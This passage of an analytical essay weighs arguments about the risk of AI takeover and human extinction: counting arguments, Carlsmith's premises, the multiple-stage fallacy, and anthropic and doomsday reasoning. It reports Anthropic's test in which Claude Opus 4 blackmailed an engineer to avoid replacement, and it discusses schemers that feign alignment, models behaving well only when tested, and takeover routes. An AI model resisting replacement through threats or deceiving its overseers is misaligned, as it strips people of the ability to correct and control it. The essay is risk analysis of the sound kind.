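The small-target argument has the same difficulty. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives its general form: a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this to a common creationist argument that so few of the possible amino acid sequences make a working protein that nature could never have found one at random. Working proteins may well be rare, but evolution finds them by keeping what works and making small changes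 to it, not by drawing each one at random from all the possible sequences.

Training doesn't select at random either, as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They are responding to a claim about schemers, AI systems that pretend to share their makers' aims until they can seize power. Carlsmith had argued in a report that a system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well for strategic reasons. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

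Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. After training on 992 problems, a network could give the right answer to all of those and any answers at all to the rest. The number of ways to do this has more than 430 million digits, and the fraction of them that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet networks do learn to add, which would never happen if training chose among these ways at random. Larger networks usually do better than smaller ones, even though they can represent more wrong answers.

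The bad solutions are also easy to reach. Belrose and Pope report that Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on new ones. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples and below 53 percent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training produced a network that was close to these bad ones but scored 98.5 percent on the new examples.

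A count of possible goals is useful only if each goal is weighted by how likely training is to produce it. Suppose that one goal in a million is safe. If all goals are equally likely, the chance of getting a safe one is one in a million. If training is a million times as likely to produce any given safe goal as any given unsafe one, the chance is 50 percent, and if the factor is ten million, it is 91 percent. Training can favour some results by far more than a factor of a million, as it does with right answers when a network is trained to add.

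### What survives of the counting argument

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning from human writing makes a human-like goal more likely. Pope had argued in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that AI systems would occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, as people do, and would resemble people because they learn from what people write. In another answer on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare learning from human writing to guessing with real words instead of random letters, which makes a hit vastly more likely but still leaves the odds astronomically bad. For example, someone who chooses each character at random from 27 keys will type a particular fifty-character sentence about once in 10⁷² tries. If that sentence has ten words, someone who picks each word at random from a list of 10,000 will produce it about once in 10⁴⁰ tries.

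The comparison assumes its conclusion by having both typists guess blindly. By the same arithmetic, a language model would almost never finish a well-known proverb correctly, yet language models do this easily. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more convincingly that learning the word "kindness" isn't the same as becoming kind. Predicting what people write about kindness requires understanding what they mean by it, but doesn't require valuing it.

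The addition example has limits too. Researchers worried for a long time about networks that memorized their training examples, and they needed a lot of trial and error to find methods that avoid the problem. The success of these methods doesn't show that the worry was foolish, and with a superintelligence there might be no second try. Researchers can also test a network on new addition problems because they know the right answers. They can't use this kind of test to distinguish two motives that lead to the same conduct everywhere they can look, and to different conduct only when a machine could actually take control.

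Belrose and Pope answer this too. They think it's a mistake to imagine a goal stored inside the machine, separate from what the machine does. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations bring out, and people call these habits a goal when that's convenient. Even a system with an explicit internal objective needn't pursue it the way an ambitious person would. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a second program picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system searched harder and harder, they argue, it would find plans that fool the second program, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never perform surgery, but it wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling operations.

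If they are right, there may be no hidden goal to discover, and a machine that behaves well in every situation it's likely to meet is aligned in every sense that matters. But they also say that nobody yet knows which habits will prevail in situations very different from the training data. A Singularity would bring many such situations, so the danger remains even if we stop describing it in terms of inner goals.

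Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he puts more weight on a looser version of his argument, which he calls hazy. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope object that people could have said the same about models memorizing their training data, and would have been wrong. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't reduce the probability of scheming to zero. The counting argument still gives us a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't come close to justifying Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Support for that has to come from premise 4, and so from evidence about what training actually does.

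### Whether training hits its target

One small experiment supports both sides. Langosco and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to collect a coin in a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin, just as Yudkowsky and Soares's barn painter could earn its reward with the wrong motive. But when the researchers also moved the coin in a few percent of the training levels, the program mostly learned to go for the coin. This small change was enough even though an enormous number of other goals would still have fitted the training. However, the researchers had to know what to change, and nobody has a complete list of the ways in which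 what earns reward might differ from what keeps humans alive.

Today's language models are far more capable than a program that plays one game, and most of them are helpful most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, but they don't find it reassuring. A model that really wants to help would do so in normal conditions, but so would a model with stranger drives that happen to agree with helpfulness in those conditions. If both are equally likely to behave well in an ordinary conversation, good behaviour there isn't evidence for either explanation, and only unusual cases can distinguish them.

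Yudkowsky and Soares's first example of such a case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running. Todd finds it worrying that a Claude model wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was "risky and unethical" and then went ahead, despite extensive training to be honest and harmless. This fits Bostrom's prediction about machines resisting interference.

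The test shows that training of this kind doesn't reliably remove harmful behaviour. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would normally act, because Anthropic designed the situation to leave it few options other than blackmail or accepting its replacement. It also doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim of its own. A model trained on many stories about desperate machines might have blackmailed the engineer because machines in such stories do that. The behaviour would still be harmful, but better training might remove it more easily than it could remove a settled wish to survive.

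If blackmail in a test makes it more likely that a model has strange drives, then good behaviour in many well-designed tests must make it less likely, if only slightly. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who work at the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of ignoring requirements like this. They say the book relies on parables and analogies and offers no theory that data could prove wrong. Mechanize has a commercial interest in AI, but that doesn't answer the complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a sufficiently capable model would recognize a test and behave well on purpose. This is a reasonable worry about a superintelligence, and it means that good results become less reassuring as models become more capable. But anyone who uses it to dismiss every good result while accepting every bad one can't learn anything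 from testing.

Evidence from present systems has limited bearing on s. Researchers can learn how often a kind of training fails, which failures they can find, and whether a repair also works in cases they didn't train for. They can't observe what a system does when it could defeat everyone who might switch it off, because no model tested so far has been in that position. A weak model may behave well partly because it lacks the opportunity to do otherwise, and its bad behavior may be either a mistake that a stronger model wouldn't make or an early version of something worse.

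### A critic and a reply

The philosopher William MacAskill accepts that an AI takeover is a serious risk, but he found the book's arguments worse than he had expected. His criticism led to a long exchange with Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who defended the book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Much of the exchange concerns whether anything learned from today's systems will carry over to a superintelligence. Bensinger's side holds that present alignment work is insufficient, but denies claiming that it is irrelevant.

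MacAskill replied that this makes their confidence harder to justify, because they would have to know in advance that every kind of safety work will fall short. That includes work done with the help of AI systems about as capable as people, in extra time that developers might gain by restricting dangerous systems or even making deals with them. He thinks many measures, both in the laboratory and in government, would each help somewhat, and that people should be taking most of them.

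MacAskill also thinks developers can learn a lot by testing models in a wide variety of environments. A commenter answered that they can't test the environments that matter. This seems right about the most dangerous case, because nobody can safely give a superintelligence a real chance to take over and see what it does. How much that matters depends partly on how fast AI improves. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress would happen in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger jump. If progress comes in smaller steps, each new system will be more like the last one researchers tested, so the test results are more likely to carry over. He suspects this explains much of why he is more optimistic than some other researchers who take the risk seriously.

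Bensinger conceded that he had misread some of MacAskill's views, and the two turned out to agree on several practical questions, including that governments should be able to monitor the computing power used for AI. He thought this agreement mattered far more than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or much higher. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher in the discussion, objected that the book emphasized the stronger claim, that superintelligence on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and failed to justify it. Governments might well take the same precautions at either level of risk, but the difference matters for estimating s, because humanity would probably survive a Singularity if the risk were 20 percent and probably wouldn't if it were 90 percent.

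## The argument that extinction is the improbable outcome

People who expect humanity to survive often make the conjunction argument, which is that several things all have to go wrong before humanity goes extinct. Somebody has to build a machine capable of taking over, its goals have to be dangerous, people have to use it anyway, and every attempt to stop it has to fail. Even if each of these is fairly likely, all of them together may not be. For example, six steps with a probability of 70 percent each have a joint probability of only 12 percent.

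### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith developed the best-known version of this argument while at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates how likely machines are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems, which are machines that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, and that make plans using a realistic picture of what power would let them do. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

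| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
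| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report. His main doubt about the second is that collections of specialized programs might do the same work without any of them planning.

He finds the third premise the hardest to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build a machine that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a machine only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and training that punishes every visible attempt to gain power might achieve a lot. Developers would also have good reasons not to release a system they knew was unsafe. However, a machine might hide its aims, developers might overestimate their control of it, or a competitor might pressure them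 into releasing it.

If the third premise is true, people are already building unsafe but tempting systems, so Carlsmith thinks serious damage is likely. He puts the probability at 65 percent rather than higher because he expects smaller accidents to come first and frighten people into acting. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. He is less confident that the damage would grow into a complete loss of power. He gives the last premise 95 percent, leaving 5 percent for the possibility that a future run by machines would turn out well.

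Carlsmith's total includes the chance that nobody builds these machines by 2070. If somebody does, the risk by his figures is 5.1 ÷ 65, or about 8 percent. Someone who accepted those figures and was certain that APS systems were coming could still give humanity a 92 percent chance of keeping control. The risk might be higher in a Singularity, however. Carlsmith paid less attention to self-improvement than many earlier writers, and he says that very rapid progress would leave less time to learn from accidents, which would raise the fourth and fifth figures.

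He also warned readers not to rely on the number. When he put low and high estimates into the same formula, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent, without publishing new figures for the premises.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should reason this way. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of getting through each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him a 75 percent chance, and he won the nomination.

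Yudkowsky names this kind of mistake in *the multiple stage fallacy*. A forecaster can list stages on the way to almost any event, give each a moderate probability and multiply them to get a tiny number, even for events that then happen. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the forecaster usually judges a late stage by how the world looks today, instead of imagining a world in which all the earlier stages have already happened. Forecasters also forget that an event can happen by another route. For example, Silver's sixth stage was a fight he expected at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates beforehand that it never took place.

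The first mistake can cause a large error. Suppose that catastrophe requires four steps and that there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each step has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it is easy, 10 percent. Before any step has happened, each has a probability of 50 percent, and multiplying the four together gives 6 percent. But if the first step happens, that is strong evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the later steps more likely. The probabilities of the four steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened, are therefore 50, 82, 89 and 90 percent, and their product is 33 percent.

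Leaving out a route to doom also makes an estimate too low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds up two routes by which an AI takeover could end in doom. The AI may be badly aligned, or it may be well aligned at first but impossible to correct later. If there is a 50 percent chance each that the AI arrives, that it takes over, that it is badly aligned and that it cannot be corrected, the two routes add up to 19 percent. A forecaster who wrongly required all four would get 6 percent.

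Carlsmith knew of both problems. He made every figure conditional, and he called the result a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous machine out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He guessed that such cases would add only a percentage point or two.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid mathematics, so the label "fallacy" doesn't refute a calculation by itself, but it is a reason to check the numbers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which applies the same method to the arrival of powerful AI, concedes that anyone who accepts such a list of steps is nearly certain to end up with a small probability. It defends its own list on the grounds that the steps are general and the figures take the earlier steps into account.

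*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accuses a blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy for splitting the argument for doom into five stages, and notes that even a 90 percent probability at every stage gives only a 59 percent chance of doom. The blogger replied that each of his estimates assumed the other stages had not prevented doom, and that people also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply. If five things must all happen and each has a 90 percent chance given the others, 59 percent is the right answer.

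### Whether catastrophe or survival needs the long list

Nate Soares went further and argued that Carlsmith should have listed the steps needed for survival, not the steps needed for catastrophe. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* notes that a person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will put each of n steps near 50 percent, and so will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. Three steps give 12.5 percent and six give 1.6 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method. Soares's own figures for a three-step version of the argument were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which give 77 percent. The six-step version gave him 69 percent, and he took the drop as a sign that he had fallen for the fallacy himself.

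Soares thinks survival, rather than extinction, requires many things to go right. To illustrate, he supposes that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent gets a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

A simple example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose someone thinks that three things each have an even chance of being true, independently of the others: alignment is easy, companies are careful, and governments step in soon enough. The eight possible combinations are then equally likely.

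| How many of the three go well | Probability | If catastrophe needs three failures | If survival needs three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5% | Survival | Survival |
| One or two | 75% | Survival | Catastrophe |
| None | 12.5% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| **Risk of catastrophe** | | **12.5%** | **87.5%** |

Both columns use the same beliefs about the three questions, but they treat mixed cases differently. The list of steps to catastrophe counts them all as survival, and the list of steps to survival counts them all as catastrophe. Neither is likely to be right. If humanity would survive half of the mixed cases, the risk is 50 percent. The risk therefore depends on what happens when some things go well and others badly, for instance when alignment is hard but governments are alert, and multiplying probabilities can't tell us that.

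Carlsmith made much the same objection to Soares's three conditions. He argued that humanity would surely have some chance even with less than twenty years to prepare, and that a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. He also argued that some events do require many things to happen. The probability that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you is tiny however one describes it. He thinks a good argument should have as many steps as its subject does, and he can't reduce the argument for catastrophe below two or three: powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. In Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's four survival stories, catastrophe also requires several failures.

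Soares has since given a longer list of what has to go right, and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. For example, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the managers of the leading company must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under enormous pressure. He admits that some of these conditions can stand in for others, and that they are correlated, because a civilization competent enough to meet one would probably meet the rest. Humanity's chance of survival is therefore at least as high as the chance that he is wrong about its competence. He finds little comfort in this after watching the American government's response to Covid-19.

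Correlation between the answers to the three questions affects both lists. If the answers were always the same, there would be no mixed cases, and both columns of the table would give 50 percent. Soares thinks the answers have a common cause, incompetence. Carlsmith doubts that they have one, since the difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on how well governments behave.

The pessimists' case is stronger on one step, the claim that machines could overtake human scientists and engineers. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that this could happen through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. On this step the optimist, rather than the pessimist, needs many assumptions to hold, because every advantage would have to fail to appear.

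But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that lists of alternatives can mislead too. If someone names ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65 percent. If the right figure for each was 3 percent, the total should have been 26 percent. A pessimist can also raise the total by adding more routes, just as a sceptic can lower an estimate by adding more stages that must all occur.

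### When the average is higher than the typical case

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a prize competition, Alex Bates draws a more optimistic conclusion from Carlsmith's steps. Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, how likely each step was if somebody invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 percent, and when Bates asked directly for the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, the average was 23.2 percent. Yet Bates's best estimate is 1.6 percent, and Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

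Bates's estimate is so far below the average because the respondents disagreed enormously, and one low probability in a chain of steps makes the whole product low. Suppose there are three steps, and each has a true probability of either 90 or 10 percent, depending on facts nobody knows yet. If both values are equally likely at each step, the average for each step is 50 percent, and there are eight equally likely worlds.

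| Steps with a 90% probability | Number of worlds | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 73% |
| Two | 3 | 8% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5 percent, but half of the worlds have a risk below 1 percent, and only one has a risk above the average. That world contributes nearly three quarters of the average. Bates used a more elaborate form of this reasoning, which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to explain why we might see no aliens.

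People should use the average when they estimate humanity's chance of survival or decide how much risk to take, because they don't know which world they are in. Suppose eight planes have these eight chances of crashing. A passenger who has to board one at random has a 12.5 percent chance of dying, even though most of the planes are safe, because the passenger can't tell which ones they are. The conditional survival probability s is an average of this kind, so Bates's survey supports a value for s of about 80 percent as far as this danger goes, not 98 percent.

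The spread matters when deciding how much to spend on research, because the more the possible worlds differ in risk, the more it is worth knowing which one we are in. If a mechanic can inspect the planes, passengers are better off if most of the danger is in one of them, because they can refuse to board it. Bates therefore recommends spending much more to find out whether our world is high-risk or low-risk, and above all whether alignment is easy. Bates also warns against treating 1.6 percent as negligible, and would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried that risk of death.

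The method assumes that catastrophe needs every step, which Soares rejects and Bates acknowledges is essential to the result. It also assumes that the steps' probabilities vary independently. If one unknown fact set all three steps in the example to 90 percent or all three to 10 percent, half of the worlds would have a 73 percent risk and the average risk would rise to 36.5 percent. It is also not obvious what it means for a world to "have" a 3 percent risk, when these probabilities describe people's confidence. Carlsmith told Soares that he dislikes putting probabilities on probabilities for this sort of reason.

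### The difficulty of killing everyone

All these figures concern catastrophe or loss of power, and extinction would require a further step. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave 800,000 people alive. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, even a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct. Whether it dies out depends on what its biology and technology allow.

So extinction also requires a conjunction of events, because every surviving group has to die out. Suppose a thousand isolated groups survive the initial disaster, and each has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is about 1 in 23,000. This is a strong reason to think that nuclear war or an ordinary epidemic would leave survivors.

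This reason is weaker against a hostile superintelligence, because the groups' fates would no longer be independent. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a machine seeking power would be working against the people who wanted to stop it. It could search for the remaining groups for as long as it liked. It might also kill them without searching, by using up or changing the food, water, air or climate they depended on.

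Soares thinks a superintelligence could kill everyone in an afternoon, by designing microscopic machines that spread silently into everyone's blood and then kill all at once. Living cells already build complicated molecular machinery, so he sees no physical obstacle, only a very hard design problem. Carlsmith replied that such stories become harder to tell without exotic technology of this kind or an unlimited ability to hack computers. Nobody knows how hard the design problem is. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, wonders whether there is an easy recipe for ending humanity that people have been too stupid to find. If there is, a superintelligence might find it for someone who wanted to use it, even if the machine itself was not trying to harm anyone.

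The physical difficulty therefore makes extinction less likely than a takeover, and how much less likely depends on the machines' goals after they took over. If half of all takeovers ended in extinction, Carlsmith's original figures would imply a 2.7 percent chance of extinction by this route before 2070. However, survivors might not feel that they had escaped if machines controlled everything.

### Whether an unproven danger is a small one

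Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence, complained in 2010 that nobody had properly argued for what he called the "Scary Idea", that advanced AI would almost certainly be disastrous unless its makers could prove its design friendly. He attributed the idea to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He expected that anyone who wrote the argument out formally would find the uncertainties far too wide to support such confidence, though he said they wouldn't support complacency either.

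He was largely right on both counts. Carlsmith did write out an argument, premise by premise, and got a range of 1 to 40 percent for the probability of doom. That range is a good reason to reject near-certainty of either doom or survival.

Another difficulty with formal arguments is that a simple model can't show AI is safe if it leaves out whatever makes AI dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) illustrates this with Alice, who has pointed a rocket at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. They agree to settle the matter with a formal model, but a realistic one would need physics and mathematics that neither of them understands. In a simple model where the Moon stands still, the rocket always hits it, but this doesn't address Bob's objection. Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to expect a bulletproof argument for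 or against the danger, and that the existing arguments on both sides aren't very good.

Some people conclude from this uncertainty that things will be fine, which the blogger Scott Alexander calls the safe uncertainty fallacy. Doubts about an argument for danger should lower one's estimate of the risk, but often not by much. Suppose someone thinks an argument has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 40 percent if it is sound and 2 percent if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be 21 percent. One such doubt is that a superintelligence might discover moral truths and act on them. Häggström (2021) considers it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* and concludes that it lowers the risk without removing it. He is also wary of calling the risk "nonzero", because people tend to hear "very small". His own estimate is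 about 10 percent over the next hundred years.

Arguments about who has the burden of proof can't settle the probability either. A court acquits a defendant when the evidence is inconclusive, because punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. A drug regulator keeps an untested medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. Both are rules for acting on poor evidence, so the acquitted defendant may well be guilty and the untested medicine may well be harmless. Requiring proof of danger before slowing AI down, or proof of safety before going ahead, is the same kind of rule, and anyone proposing it still needs an estimate of s to know how much it would risk.

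## Arguments from past survival and from our place in history

Some people estimate humanity's chances of survival without considering AI. They point out that *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000 years, and that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. Others ask how likely a person is to be alive just before the end, or at the most important moment in history.

### The track record

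Humanity's long past is good evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to set an upper limit on the hazard rate, the yearly probability of extinction for a species that has survived so far. If this rate is constant at μ, the probability of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the real rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, it would have had one chance in ten, so the real rate is probably below that too. Counting from an earlier date lowers both limits.

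| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk is probably below | Annual risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even if the risk of natural extinction is 1 in 14,000 a year, it adds up to only 0.7 percent a century. Someone who puts b, the probability of surviving a century without a Singularity, at 98 percent accepts a 2 percent risk of extinction in such a world, and must therefore think most of that risk comes from people.

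The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined since the record began, so it doesn't cover new dangers that people create. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit.

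The nuclear age is also too short to put a useful limit on the risk by itself. By the same formula, a risk of nearly 3 percent a year would have left humanity one chance in ten of getting from 1945 to 2026, and would leave it only a 6 percent chance of surviving the next hundred years. People don't have even one year of experience with superintelligence. The track record therefore helps to estimate the natural part of b, but it can't supply a value for s.

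Failed predictions of the end of the world are weaker evidence than the fossils. If one in twenty such predictions were right, a hundred in a row would fail only 0.6 percent of the time, so the people who make them are clearly unreliable as a group. But a religious prophecy and a forecast based on how engineers train machines may have nothing in common except their conclusion. The record is also biased, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction.

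### Whether survivors can trust the record

Anthropic reasoning takes into account that only observers who exist can see any evidence. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people who ignore this will underestimate any danger that could have wiped them out. In one of their examples, a huge volcanic eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has one chance in ten of surviving it. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, and people survive in only 5 of the other 50. Survivors therefore find an eruption in their past in 5 of 55 histories, or 9 percent, while the true probability is 50 percent, 5.5 times as high. The 45 histories with no survivors are the "anthropic shadow".

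Max Tegmark and Bostrom gave a more extreme case in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*. If intelligent observers need at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, they will always find that their planet has survived that long, even if disasters sterilize a typical region of space every thousand years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether this effect undermines their limit. They found that it changes the limit by less than a factor of two if the time at which a species becomes able to study its past depends on chance. In a world where species usually die out within a thousand years, the few that develop science will have done so unusually early and will look back on about a thousand years of history, whereas humans look back on at least 200,000. The record would be uninformative only if no species could develop science early, however lucky it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find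 this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but thinks they don't need to correct for this. Surviving for a long time is itself more likely where eruptions are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel.

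For example, suppose that geologists find one eruption in ten equal periods. This record is about 40 times as likely with a 10 percent chance of an eruption in each period as with a 50 percent chance. If people had one chance in ten of surviving the eruption, the probability of both the record and their survival is a tenth as large in each case, so the ratio is still about 40. The survivors can therefore estimate the chance of an eruption from the record without adjusting for their own survival.

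The shadow seems convincing because it resembles cases where selection does hide the evidence. Thomas imagines a woman fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, who learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, people could not have found a fatal eruption in their past, but their survival is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

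Thomas's arithmetic seems right for dangers that could have struck many times. The dispute hardly matters for a Singularity, because there have been no past Singularities that people might have survived by luck. There is therefore no reason to lower s because of the shadow or to raise it because of the long record.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses a person's place in the order of human births to estimate how many more humans there will be. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed it in the 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. The argument relies on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were random samples from all observers of some relevant kind, such as all the humans who will ever live.

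Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and both seem equally likely at first. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, so someone alive today has a birth rank of about 100 billion. A randomly chosen human has a 1 in 200 billion chance of having that exact rank under the smaller total, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance under the larger. The rank is therefore 1,000 times more likely under the smaller total, which moves the odds from even to 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Using similar totals, Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, starts with 95 percent confidence in the larger population and ends with 98 percent confidence in the smaller one.

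If the total is 200 billion people, extinction could still be centuries away. If the population settles at 10 billion and people live for 80 years, there will be 125 million births a year, and the remaining 100 billion will take 800 years. Extinction in 80 years would mean a total of about 110 billion, and the argument raises the odds of that total relative to 200 billion by a factor of only 1.8. The argument counts heavily against a vast future but barely distinguishes between extinction in 80 years and extinction in 800.

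How much the argument lowers s therefore depends on what survivors would do. If trillions of people would go on to settle the galaxy, the argument makes survival look very unlikely. If people now alive would instead live for thousands of years and have few children, there would be few births in total and the argument would hardly apply, unless one counts years of life instead of births.

It also matters whether machines count as observers. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, notes that if a much larger civilization of thinking machines replaced humanity, people alive today would be among the first intelligent beings on Earth. If machines count, the doomsday argument makes such a takeover as improbable as a vast human future. It favours an end after which there are few observers of any kind, and gives no reason to think that AI will be the cause. *Philosophical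 Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* considers a universe with many civilizations, where someone who accepts the argument should worry more about dangers that would strike civilizations everywhere, but no more than before about dangers peculiar to Earth. A Singularity might be either kind of danger.

People usually block the doomsday argument by adding the self-indication assumption, that a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If there are 1,000 times as many people, there are 1,000 times as many chances to be one of them. The hypothesis of a larger total population therefore starts with a higher probability, which exactly offsets the effect of birth rank.

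| Odds of 200 billion against 200 trillion | Self-sampling only | With self-indication added |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| After considering that one exists | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| After considering one's birth rank | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The assumption seems to settle questions that only an experiment should settle. Bostrom imagines physicists choosing between two theories, one in which the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and another in which it contains a trillion times as many. A philosopher tells them not to bother with their experiment, because the second theory is already a trillion times as likely. Suppose they run it anyway, and it favours the first theory by a million to one. By the same reasoning, the philosopher should still think the second theory is a million times as likely.

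Mogensen defends part of the assumption by building on a suggestion from Bradley Monton. The philosopher in Bostrom's story also knows that she occupies one particular place and time, which a random observer is less likely to occupy in a larger population. This cancels the trillion-to-one advantage, so she should wait for the experiment after all. But losing that advantage could revive the doomsday argument, because the advantage was supposed to offset the birth rank. Mogensen argues that the birth rank adds no new information. Anyone who knows that their place and time would be occupied even if humanity died out early already knows that they came before everyone who exists only in the longer future.

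*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) claims that giving extra weight to large populations doesn't defeat the argument once one considers the different ways observers might be spread through the universe. It concludes that the annual risk of a global catastrophe is above 0.2 percent. If that continued for a century, the total risk would be at least 18 percent.

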